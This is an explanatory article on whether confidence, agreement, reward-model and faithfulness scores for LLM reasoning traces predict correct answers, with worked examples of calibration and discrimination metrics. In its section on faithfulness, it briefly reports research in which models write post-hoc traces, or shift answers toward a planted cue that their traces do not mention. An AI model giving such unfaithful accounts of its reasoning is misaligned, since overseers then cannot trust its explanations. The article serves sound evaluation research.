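# Do confidence and faithfulness scores for model reasoning predict correct answers?

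## Reasoning traces and the scores attached to them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token it could write next. When a question requires reasoning, current models usually write the reasoning first and the answer last. The written reasoning is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Early on, users had to elicit it by showing the model worked examples or adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, developers have trained models to write traces unprompted. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and uses the notation T, A = M(x, C), where a model M takes a prompt x and context C and returns a trace T and an answer A.

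Here is a small problem. A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 20 rolls in the morning, and in the afternoon sells half of what remains. How many rolls are left? A model might write:

1. Three trays of 12 rolls make 3 × 12 = 36 rolls.
2. After the morning, 36 − 20 = 14 rolls remain.
3. Half of 14 is 7, so the baker sells 7 rolls in the afternoon.
4. That leaves 14 − 7 = 7 rolls.

Final answer: 7.

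The four numbered lines are the trace, each line is a step, and the 7 at the end is the final answer, which should be 8. The error is in step 2, since 36 − 20 is 16. Steps 3 and 4 calculate correctly from that wrong result, and graders differ over how to score such steps. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) includes a prompt for a model acting as step verifier, with an example that asks for 15% of 80. A step that computes 0.15 × 80 = 120 gets −1, and so does the next step, which only carries the 120 forward. The baker's trace has three bad steps under that rule, but only one if graders mark only new errors.

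### Kinds of score

A token-probability score condenses the probabilities of the tokens in a response into one number. Suppose a short answer has four tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product, 0.324, is the probability of the whole string, and its natural logarithm is −1.13. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) measure uncertainty as the negative log-probability, −Σ log P(token | everything before it), which is 0 at best and has no upper limit. This measure penalizes long responses. A 100-token trace in which every token had probability 0.95 has a log-probability of −5.13, far worse than the short answer's, even though one of the short answer's tokens had a probability of only 0.5. Averaging over the tokens removes this effect. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the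 Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean of the m token probabilities, exp((1/m) Σ ln pᵢ), which always lies between 0 and 1 and comes to 0.75 for the short answer and 0.95 for the long trace. This score measures how predictable the wording was, not the probability that the answer is right, and most of the wording in a trace has little to do with whether a step such as 36 − 20 = 14 is correct. Some methods, including two described in *Probability is Not Enough* (2026), therefore weight tokens by their relevance to the final answer.

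Stated confidence is simpler to get because the user can ask the model for it. Hobelsberger and colleagues prompt for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, while other researchers ask for a probability between 0 and 1. This works with any model that accepts text, including commercial ones that do not disclose token probabilities. But the model generates the number as text, and the procedure doesn't ensure that it matches either the token probabilities or how often the model is right.

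An agreement score is the share of runs that end in a given answer when the same question is run several times with random sampling. If ten runs on the baker problem end in 8 seven times, in 7 twice and in 6 once, the majority answer scores 0.7. The trace above, which ended in 7, would score 0.2 if the score is assigned to each response rather than to the majority answer. With n runs, the possible values range from 1/n to 1. Ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one, and Hobelsberger and colleagues point out that no number of runs will reveal the error if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

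A process reward model is a second model that developers train to grade each step. On the baker's trace it might return 0.98, 0.04, 0.15 and 0.12. Many such models output a probability between 0 and 1 for each step, while others output a raw reward, which can be any positive or negative number. An outcome reward model, the older alternative, gives the whole response a single score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built one in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a verifier to output the probability that a solution is correct. They acknowledge that some of the solutions labelled correct reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

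A faithfulness score measures how much the final answer depended on the steps the model wrote. Researchers usually test this by altering the trace and letting the model finish from there. If a researcher corrects step 2 to read 16 and the model still answers 7, the answer probably didn't depend on the written steps. The score is either a yes or no, or the share of such alterations that changed the answer, from 0 to 1. The calculation doesn't use the right answer, 8. There is no strong reason to assume, without testing, that faithfulness scores correlate with correct answers.

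Researchers also train predictors on a model's hidden activations. *Confidence over Time* (2026) treats these internal-state scores as a fourth line of confidence estimation, alongside token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement, and notes that they can be resource-intensive or need a large validation set from the same domain. They also require access to the model's internals. Scores also differ in whether a high value indicates a right or a wrong answer. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, define theirs as the probability that a response is wrong.

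A user can have the system withhold answers with poor scores, or can sample several answers and keep the one with the best score. Cobbe and colleagues, for example, draw 100 candidate solutions to each test problem and return the one their verifier ranks highest. Roughly speaking, both uses require only that correct answers tend to outscore incorrect ones (discrimination). A user can also send doubtful answers to a person, but must then decide when a check is worth its price. If a check costs $2 and an uncaught error costs $40, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 5%. To apply that rule, the user needs a score that can be used as a probability (calibration).

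### Correct answers, valid steps, faithful traces

An answer is correct when it matches the answer key. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties of the reasoning trace, validity and faithfulness. A trace is valid when each step follows the rules of the subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. It is faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. People often confuse correctness, validity and faithfulness, partly because a good response has all three.

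A trace can contain invalid steps even when it is faithful and its answer is correct. If the baker's trace had a second error, giving half of 14 as 6 in step 3, step 4 would be 14 − 6 = 8. That is the correct answer, and the model may well have used all the wrong numbers to reach it. Mavi and colleagues found 60 correct answers with flawed steps among 879 test cases (about 7%) from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. In one, the model made up ages of 5 and 15 for two people whose ages the problem never gave. The question concerned only the sum of their ages, so the made-up values did not affect the answer.

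A trace can also be unfaithful when its steps and answer are correct. A model that was trained on the baker problem may recall the answer, 8, before it writes anything, and then produce a flawless derivation that had no effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues call this post-hoc reasoning. They also survey experiments in which researchers planted a cue in the prompt, such as a professor's suggested answer. The model's answer shifted towards the cue, but the trace often didn't mention it.

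In arithmetic, a faithful trace with valid steps cannot end in a wrong answer, because correct inferences from true premises give true results. This assumes that validity covers the reading of the question and the last line as well as the calculations in between. The only exception is a faulty answer key, which can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Outside arithmetic, it depends on how validity is defined. "Penguins live in hot places, Miami is hot, so penguins are common in Miami" is fine as inference, but its first premise is false, so a grader who checks facts will fail it and one who checks only logic will not. Some questions also have answers that are only generally true. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) discusses the question of whether wood conducts electricity. Generally it does not, but damp wood can, so a model that reasons soundly about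 damp wood will be marked wrong.

Both correct and wrong answers can come with faithful or unfaithful traces. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label traces by four models and counted 605 correct and faithful, 185 correct and unfaithful, 189 wrong and faithful, and 204 wrong and unfaithful. The baker's trace belongs with the 189 wrong but faithful traces if the model really did use its 14. Annotators can't see a model's internal process, so the experts relied on surface signs such as skipped steps. They marked 57.71% of the unfaithful traces that way because of gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps, which under the definitions above look at least as much like failures of validity as of faithfulness.

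The word "faithful" also has several meanings. *GRACE* (2026) is a benchmark of reasoning over a supplied text, and a step there is faithful if that text supports it. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, either because the model fell back on correct memorised knowledge or because it corrected itself later. Faithfulness here means support from the text, not whether the trace reflects what produced the answer. Wang and colleagues list definitions that are even further from that second meaning. One group of researchers reserves "unfaithful" for responses with a right answer and a wrong process, so every unfaithful response has a correct answer by definition. Another counts a response as faithful when trace and answer are both right or both wrong. A correlation between labels like these and correct answers would result partly from the definition.

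### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on whether scores predict correctness comes from public question sets with an answer key. Three of these sets are mathematical. GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 school-level word problems that take between 2 and 8 steps of basic arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. AQuA, from *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), has algebra problems in the style of graduate admission tests, with five options each. StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 questions from Geva and colleagues, and CommonsenseQA, from Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), test common sense. TriviaQA, from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), has some 95,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts. It was designed as a reading test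 with documents attached, but studies of confidence often leave the documents out and so test recall.

| Benchmark | Sample question | Answer | Format | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. How many does each get? | 6 | open number | near 0 |
| MATH | From one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, how many different pairs can Tom choose? | 7 | open number or expression | near 0 |
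| AQuA | Two cards come at random from a pack of 52. What is the probability that both are kings? | C (1/221) | five options | 1 in 5 |
| StrategyQA | Did Aristotle use a laptop? | no | yes/no | 1 in 2 |
| CommonsenseQA | Where on a river could an upright cup catch water on a sunny day? | waterfall | five options | 1 in 5 |
| TriviaQA | Which 1961 commando film drew on the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War? | The Guns of Navarone | free text | near 0 |

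In a multi-hop question, the answer to one part is needed to answer the next. Geva and colleagues give the example "Was Tom Cruise married to the female star of Inland Empire?", which requires first finding out who the star was. In multi-hop benchmarks such as HotpotQA, the answers are mostly names or short phrases. StrategyQA is also multi-hop, but its questions leave the steps unstated. The question about Aristotle, for example, doesn't mention comparing his lifetime with the date of an invention. Some CommonsenseQA items hardly need steps at all. Nwadike and colleagues cite one about where Sammy should go to find people, with "populated areas" among the options, and observe that word association may be enough to answer it. A trace written for such an item can easily contribute nothing to the answer.

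The answer format affects the scores. On a yes/no question, the majority answer's share of ten samples cannot fall below 0.5. The minimum is 0.2 with five options and 0.1 when the answer is an open number. Agreement of 0.6 is therefore close to the minimum on StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions, but a fairly strong signal on GSM8K, which has open-number answers. Bad reasoning also reaches the right answer far more often when there are only two options. Free-text answers are harder to compare because two samples may give the same answer in different words. Hobelsberger and colleagues therefore measure similarity of meaning, using one method based on sentence embeddings and another that estimates whether one answer entails the other. For MATH, exact matching suffices once the grader has normalised the notation, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same.

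Answer keys can also be wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain breaking errors. That was negligible in 2021, when models failed much of the set. Current models solve nearly all of it, so if a model misses 3%, faulty problems could account for a good part of its apparent mistakes. A score that correctly rated those answers highly would then be penalized. Newer competitions leave models more room to make real mistakes, but some have very few problems. The 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, one of the sets in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), has 30, each with an integer answer from 0 to 999. On commonsense questions, people scored 88.9% on CommonsenseQA and 87% on StrategyQA, so some of the answers marked as model errors are probably ones on which sensible people disagree.

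## What it means for a score to predict correctness

To check a score of 0.6, we need to know which event it refers to. The event may be that this answer is right, that the model usually gets this question right, that one step of the trace is valid, or that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from a certain point. Papers tend to call scores for all of these events confidence, but a score that predicts one of them perfectly can predict another badly.

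### Four events

Suppose a model attempts the baker problem ten times and gets the right answer, 8, six times. One of the four failures is the trace with 36 − 20 = 14 in step 2 and a final answer of 7. A score that perfectly predicts whether each response is correct would be 0 for that trace and 1 for each of the six correct responses. A score that perfectly predicts the model's success rate on the question would be 0.6 for all ten responses, assuming the ten attempts match the true rate.

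A perfect score for step validity is 1 for step 1 and 0 for step 2. The chance of eventual success starts at 0.6, the model's success rate on the question, before the model writes anything. It might rise to 0.65 after the correct first step, then fall to 0.1 after the error in step 2, since models occasionally correct such errors. It stays low after step 3, even though that step halves 14 correctly and a grader who marks only new errors would accept it. Once the model gives 7 as its final answer, the chance is 0. Developers train some process reward models to estimate this chance and others to judge validity, so two models can score step 3 differently without either being wrong.

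Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish response calibration, which compares a score with the correctness of one response, from capability calibration, which compares it with the model's success rate on the question. They write μ for that success rate. If a score s depends only on the question, its average squared error against individual responses is

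(s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

For the baker question, a score of s = 0.6 has zero squared error against the success rate, but its average squared error against the ten responses is still 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This error comes from randomness in the model's sampling, and no score computed from the question alone can remove it. The success rate matches the correctness of every response only when the model always succeeds on a question or always fails.

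The appropriate target depends on the decision. Someone who plans to let the model try four times wants the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which is 1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.974 if each attempt has a 60% chance of success. The correctness of a single response predicts this poorly, because four times in ten it is 0, which implies that the model will never solve the problem. On 500 MATH problems with the model Qwen3-8B, Yang and colleagues used the correctness of one response to predict success within k attempts, and the mean squared error grew from 0.054 for one attempt to 0.154 for 64. Predictions from the measured success rate were almost exact. A response-level score also can't help someone decide how much compute to use on a question, because the model has to write the response first. But someone about to act on one particular answer most needs to know whether that answer is correct, which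 the success rate doesn't show.

A success rate is also an estimate. Six successes in ten attempts give a 95% interval for the true rate of about 0.31 to 0.83. For a true rate μ and k attempts, the standard error is √(μ(1 − μ)/k), which here is about 0.15 for ten attempts and 0.05 for a hundred. Yang and colleagues chose a hundred. An early method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) used thirty. If the model answered a question correctly 20 times out of 30, the training data for its "I know" score contained 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown, which pushes the score towards two thirds.

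*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning, with a different target each time. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so the target is its success rate over a group of sampled responses. After reasoning, it also has a trace and an answer, so the target is whether that response is correct. The calibration reward for each statement is 1 − (confidence − target)². On the baker question, the target is 0.6 before every attempt, and afterwards it is 1 for the six correct attempts and 0 for the four incorrect ones.

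To test whether this matching matters, they also trained a version with the targets swapped and compared the confidence each version stated after reasoning. On held-out mathematics problems, matched targets gave a smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy only for the larger of two models. The gap was 0.022 with matched targets and 0.087 with swapped ones for the model with 30 billion parameters, but 0.028 and 0.024 for the one with 7 billion. On three question-answering sets unlike the training data, the matched version had the smaller gap at both sizes. For the larger model on TriviaQA, the gap was 0.111 with matched targets and 0.256 with swapped ones.

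The algebra above suggests the cause of the damage. When the model states its confidence before reasoning, 0/1 outcomes are a noisier version of the success rate, and with enough data both lead to the same number. But if it states its confidence afterwards, the success rate is the wrong target because it rewards the model for giving a right and a wrong response the same score. The experiment is imperfect, however, because only the swapped version was also rewarded for correct answers during its warm-up phase.

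### Calibration and discrimination

Even when the event is clearly defined, a score can fail on calibration, discrimination or both. A score is perfectly calibrated if a fraction p of the answers scored p are correct. Discrimination depends only on whether correct answers score higher than incorrect ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

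ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the N answers. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence pᵢ and the outcome cᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)².

For discrimination, most papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The simplest way to calculate it, which Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, set out for medical prediction models, is to pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and count how often the correct answer has the higher score. With ties counting half,

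AUROC = (pairs won + ½ × pairs tied) / (number correct × number incorrect).

It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for a score that carries no information.

Suppose a model answers ten different questions and gets six right. Confidence score A is 0.6 for every answer. Confidence score B is 0.99 for the six correct answers and 0.95 for the four wrong ones.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.374 |
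| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.361 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Errors it predicts among the ten | 4 | 0.26 |

Score A has an ECE of 0 because its mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.6. Its AUROC is 0.5 because all 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer tie. With score B, all ten answers fall into one bin from 0.9 to 1, where the mean confidence is 0.974 and the accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is 0.374. Yet the correct answer has the higher score in all 24 pairs, which makes the AUROC 1.

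Which score is better depends on what the user knows. The user in the earlier example pays $2 for a check and $40 for an uncaught error, so checking saves money only when the chance of error is above 5%. Score A puts that chance at 40% for every answer, so the user checks all ten, pays $20 and catches every error. Score B puts it at 1% or 5%. A user who takes those numbers literally checks nothing and loses $160 on four errors. But a user who has learned from earlier answers that a score of 0.95 means an answer is likely to be wrong checks only those four and pays $8.

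Score A therefore suits someone who must use the scores as probabilities without adjusting them, or who wants to forecast how many answers in a batch will be wrong. Score B is better for someone who only has to choose the best candidates. It is also better for someone with enough marked answers to set a cutoff, who can correct the scores by replacing 0.99 with a number near 1 and 0.95 with a number near 0. No such replacement helps score A, because it gives every answer the same value.

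The Brier score favours score A (0.24) over score B (0.361), even though score B separates right from wrong answers perfectly. For a group of answers that share a confidence p and have accuracy a, the mean squared error is (p − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term measures miscalibration, and the second measures how much the score leaves right and wrong answers mixed together. Score A's error comes entirely from the second term, and score B's entirely from the first. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) calls the Brier score strictly proper, which means that only the true probability minimizes its expected value. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an expected error of 0.24, and any other number gives more. This makes the Brier score a good summary of calibration and separation together, but you cannot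 tell from a single Brier score which of the two is poor.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that raising all of a model's confidences by the same amount leaves its AUROC unchanged. AUROC therefore also works for scores that are not on a scale from 0 to 1.

Both kinds of score occur in practice. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about constant confidences like score A's, and one of the comparison models Finlay and colleagues trained comes very close to giving them. This model, which states its confidence only before reasoning, had an ECE of 0.023, almost the same as CALIBER's 0.022, but its AUROC was 0.508, against 0.797 for CALIBER. Its accuracy was 82.8%, so stating 0.828 every time would have given it a Brier score of 0.142, and its actual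 score was 0.143.

*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) reports a case like score B. Some of the models tested return a probability for each listed option without writing any reasoning. On 52 diagnostic cases, Microsoft-Decision-1 assigned its chosen answers a mean probability of 0.73, but only 40% of them were correct, so its ECE was 0.331. Its AUROC was still 0.811.

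### Answering only some of the questions

Many users care less about either quality than about how accurate the system is when it withholds its least confident answers. Coverage is the share of answers that score at or above a cutoff. Selective accuracy is the accuracy of those answers, and risk is 1 minus selective accuracy. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the cutoff moves from high to low. With score B, a cutoff of 0.99 gives 60% coverage at zero risk, and a cutoff of 0.95 gives full coverage at 40% risk. With score A, every cutoff gives either full coverage at 40% risk or no answers.

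Some papers plot the same information as an accuracy-rejection curve, with the share of withheld answers on the horizontal axis, and report the area under it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists both this area and the coverage a score achieves at a fixed accuracy among its measures. Coverage at a fixed accuracy is easier to interpret, because a buyer can learn from it that a model can answer, for example, 70% of questions with 98% accuracy, which can't be learned from an area of 0.93.

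In the rheumatology study, a low ECE did not ensure high coverage. On the diagnostic cases, Clef had an ECE of 0.066 and GPT-6 Sol had 0.074, but only 5 of Clef's 52 answers met a cutoff of 0.90, compared with 23 of GPT-6 Sol's. All of the answers that met the cutoff were correct. Part of the difference is that GPT-6 Sol had more correct answers overall, 40 compared with 31.

The possible gain also depends on how many answers the system withholds. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the correctness of an attempt partly from the model's record on similar tasks. Withholding the least confident 10% of attempts raised success on agent tasks by up to 8.7 percentage points. The most any score could add by withholding 10% of attempts is 10 points, and only if the original accuracy were exactly 90% and every withheld attempt were an error.

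### Where the measures mislead

It is hard to tell whether a score predicts correctness when a model makes very few errors. GPT-6 Sol matched the answer key on 171 of 172 rheumatology exam questions. With one error, AUROC is just the share of correct answers that score higher than the one marked wrong, and Madrid-García and colleagues chose not to report it when there were fewer than five errors. They also suspect that the key is out of date on the question GPT-6 Sol was marked wrong for, which is about preventing hip fractures.

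ECE and selective accuracy don't help much here either. A constant confidence of 1 would have had an ECE of 0.006 on this set, which is better than the 0.014 to 0.016 of GPT-6 Sol's actual probabilities. Yet those probabilities put the single error below 0.90 and 170 correct answers above it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, object to the area under the accuracy-rejection curve for a similar reason. If nearly all answers are correct, the area is large for any score, even a useless one. A fair comparison of two scores therefore uses the same answers from the same model.

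Huang and colleagues also show that the definition of a correct answer can change which score predicts correctness best. They graded GPT-3.5's free-text answers to TriviaQA by word overlap with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and varied the threshold for counting an answer as correct. The negative log-probability of the response had the lowest AUROC of the scores they compared when the threshold was below 0.2, and the highest when it was above 0.8.

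When a model states its confidence, many of its answers get the same score. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B classify film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used only eight different values, and more than half of its answers got exactly 95%. Withholding the least confident 23.6% of answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but a user who wanted 98% had to withhold 39.7%, because there was no cutoff in between.

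Ties also make the area under the curve depend on how researchers join the points. On average over four classification sets, agreement among four samples ranked first of five methods with straight lines (0.808) and last with steps (0.683). The probability of the answer token, which has hardly any ties, scored 0.723 both times. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps, and they are surely right, because a straight line between two cutoffs credits the score with intermediate choices that the user doesn't have.

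AUROC can mislead when many answers have tied scores. The formula in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) counts only pairs with a strict inequality, so as written it would give score A an AUROC of 0 rather than 0.5. Even when ties get half credit, a few answers outside the tie can account for all of the AUROC above chance. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, 97 share the top confidence, and the other three are all wrong, the AUROC is 0.575. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.527 to 0.683 for small models, driven by the 3 to 13% of responses below the top confidence.

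ECE depends on how the answers are binned. Suppose 50 answers have a confidence of 0.52 and 30% of them are correct, while another 50 have a confidence of 0.58 and 80% are correct. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 answers fall in the 0.5 to 0.6 bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.55, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.22. But finer bins hold fewer answers, which makes the accuracy in each bin noisier. If a bin holds ten answers that each have an 80% chance of being correct, its accuracy will miss 0.8 by about 0.1 on average by chance, so a perfectly calibrated score can look miscalibrated.

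The ECE can also depend on which bin includes a shared edge. With twenty bins, score B's 0.95 lies exactly on an edge. Assigning it to the lower bin puts the right and wrong answers in different bins and gives an ECE of 0.386, while assigning it to the upper bin leaves the ECE at 0.374. Scores often fall on edges when models give round numbers, which is why Madrid-García and colleagues specify their convention. The bins themselves also vary between papers. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* uses 15 bins of equal width, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) adds a variant with flexible bins. The difference between an ECE of 0.05 in one paper and 0.07 in another may therefore come entirely from the binning.

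A test set that mixes very easy and very hard questions can make a score look much more useful than it is. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. The easy question has nine correct responses, and all ten score 1. The hard question has one correct response, and all ten score 0. Pooling the twenty responses gives 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. The correct response scores higher in 81 of them, always because it answers the easy question and the incorrect one answers the hard question. Another 18 pairs tie and count as half, so the AUROC is 0.9. Within each question the AUROC is only 0.5, because every response has the same score, so the score can't help choose among them.

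Zhou and colleagues calculate two quantities. Within-question AUROC is the chance that a correct response has a higher score than an incorrect response to the same question, averaged over the questions that have both. Cross-question discrimination is the chance that, of two questions with different success rates, the one the model solves more often has the higher mean score. They computed four token-probability scores for five models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and cross-question discrimination was higher than within-question AUROC in all twenty combinations.

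Picking the best of ten sampled answers requires a score that separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question (within-question discrimination). A score that only separates questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong (cross-question discrimination) can be enough for routing hard questions to a person. Many benchmarks supply one response per question, and an AUROC computed from such data cannot show whether a score detects bad reasoning or only hard questions.

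### How many answers an AUROC needs

An AUROC from a finite test set is an estimate, and its precision depends mostly on the rarer outcome. Grolleau and colleagues give a formula for its variance. With N answers, a share φ of them correct, and a true AUROC of θ, it is

θ(1 − θ) × [1 + (N/2 − 1)(1 − θ)/(2 − θ) + (N/2 − 1)θ/(1 + θ)] / [φ(1 − φ)N²].

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. For an AUROC of 0.80, it gives the following.

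| Answers | Errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (one year's AIME) | 3 | 0.53 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.66 to 0.94 |
| 1,319 (the GSM8K test set) | 40 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

A thousand answers with ten errors tell us much less about how well a score predicts correctness than a thousand with a hundred errors. This research therefore gets harder as models improve, because confidence intervals widen as accuracy on a benchmark approaches 100%, even if the number of questions stays the same. Grolleau and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb of at least 100 cases of each outcome, and they recommend an interval no wider than 0.1. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) uses a cruder worst-case figure for the standard error, 1/(2√n), where n is the size of the smaller group. This gives 0.079 for 40 errors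 and 0.041 for 150.

Published intervals also narrow as the number of questions grows. The model Jev had an AUROC of 0.904 on the Spanish version of the 172 examination questions, with an interval of 0.843 to 0.956 based on 12 errors. On the 52 diagnostic cases its AUROC was 0.737, with an interval of 0.598 to 0.859, which ranges from a weak signal to a strong one. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.901 for the same model on 1,273 questions, with an interval of 0.880 to 0.920.

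The variance formula gives a variance of 0 for score B's perfect AUROC, even though ten answers are too few to remove all uncertainty. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) notes that a closely related formula assumes no ties, but stated confidence produces many. Many researchers instead resample the test questions, recalculate the AUROC a few thousand times and report the spread. They should resample whole questions, because responses to the same question are not independent.

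Two scores tested on the same answers can differ reliably even if their confidence intervals overlap. An unlucky set of questions tends to make both scores look worse, so part of the sampling error cancels in the difference. Grolleau and colleagues describe a standard test that accounts for this. A gap of 0.03 between AUROCs from two different papers, each with a few dozen wrong answers, is usually not evidence that one score is better.

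## Measuring calibration when the score is not a probability

ECE and the Brier score require a score between 0 and 1, but many scores for reasoning, such as log-probabilities and raw rewards, lie outside that range. Researchers often convert such scores to that range before computing ECE, as *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* does. The result then depends partly on the conversion formula.

In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, write a trace for each of 300 GSM8K problems. Zhao averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each trace's first step and applied four formulas to that average, written ℓ in the table. Two of the formulas use the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

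| Formula | Confidence when ℓ = −0.05 | Range over the 300 problems | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ(ℓ) | 0.49 | 0.475 to 0.500 | 0.133 |
| σ(ℓ + 1.5) | 0.81 | 0.802 to 0.818 | 0.186 |
| exp(ℓ) | 0.95 | 0.906 to 1.000 | 0.254 |
| linear rescaling of ℓ | 0.995 | 0.990 to 1.000 | 0.265 |

All four formulas increase with ℓ, so they put the 300 answers in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation with correctness, which runs from −1 to 1 and uses only the order of the values, was therefore 0.166 for all four. Yet the ECE doubled from the first formula to the last. Each formula gives all the answers scores in a narrow range, so the ECE is roughly the distance from that range to the model's accuracy of 63%. The formula σ(ℓ) has the lowest ECE only because 0.63 is closer to 0.49 than to 0.81. If the model had solved 81% of the problems, σ(ℓ + 1.5) would have had an ECE near 0 without separating right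 from wrong answers any better.

The last two ECE values are too low for an accuracy of 63%. ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy, so confidences of 0.906 or more imply an ECE of at least 0.276, and confidences of 0.990 or more imply at least 0.36. Both reported values would fit an accuracy of about 73%, so they may come from a different run. If accuracy were 63% for all four formulas, their ECE values would differ even more.

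### Rank calibration

Huang and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't need a probability. It requires only that average correctness fall as uncertainty rises. Each response has an uncertainty U and a correctness A, which can be 0 or 1 or, for free text, a grade in between. The regression function

reg(u) = E[A | U = u]

is the average correctness of responses with uncertainty u. If answers are simply right or wrong, it is the accuracy at that level of uncertainty. The score is rank-calibrated if, for every value u,

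P(U ≤ u) = P(reg(U) ≥ reg(u)).

The left side is the share of responses that are at most as uncertain as u. The right side is the share whose expected correctness is at least as high as at u. So if a response is among the 10% least uncertain, its expected correctness should be among the top 10%. The rank-calibration error, or RCE, is the average difference between the two shares:

RCE = E | P(reg(U′) ≥ reg(U)) − P(U′ ≤ U) |,

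where U′ is the uncertainty of a second, independent response. For a confidence score, where high values are good, the second inequality becomes C′ ≥ C.

The regression function is unknown, so Huang and colleagues estimate it with bins. They sort the responses by uncertainty, divide them into bins of equal size (20 in their experiments) and compute each bin's mean uncertainty and mean correctness. For each bin, they then calculate the share of other bins whose mean correctness is at least as high and the share whose mean uncertainty is no higher. The estimated RCE is the average absolute difference between these two shares.

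Suppose there are four bins of ten answers, with accuracies of 1.0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 from least to most uncertain. For the second bin, two of the three other bins are at least as accurate but only one is less uncertain, so the absolute difference is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. For the third bin, one other bin is at least as accurate and two are less uncertain, so the absolute difference is again 1/3. The first and last bins have the same rank on both measures, so their differences are 0. The estimated RCE is the average, (0 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/4 = 1/6.

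An indication diagram plots the same comparison bin by bin, with the percentile of uncertainty on the horizontal axis and the percentile of average correctness on the vertical axis. The bars of a rank-calibrated score follow the falling diagonal. In the example, the second bar is too short, because those answers were worse than their low uncertainty implied, and the third is too tall. The diagram can show where in its range a score goes wrong, which a single number cannot. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, Huang and colleagues found that one score, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, gave many good answers uncertainty values at the upper end of its range.

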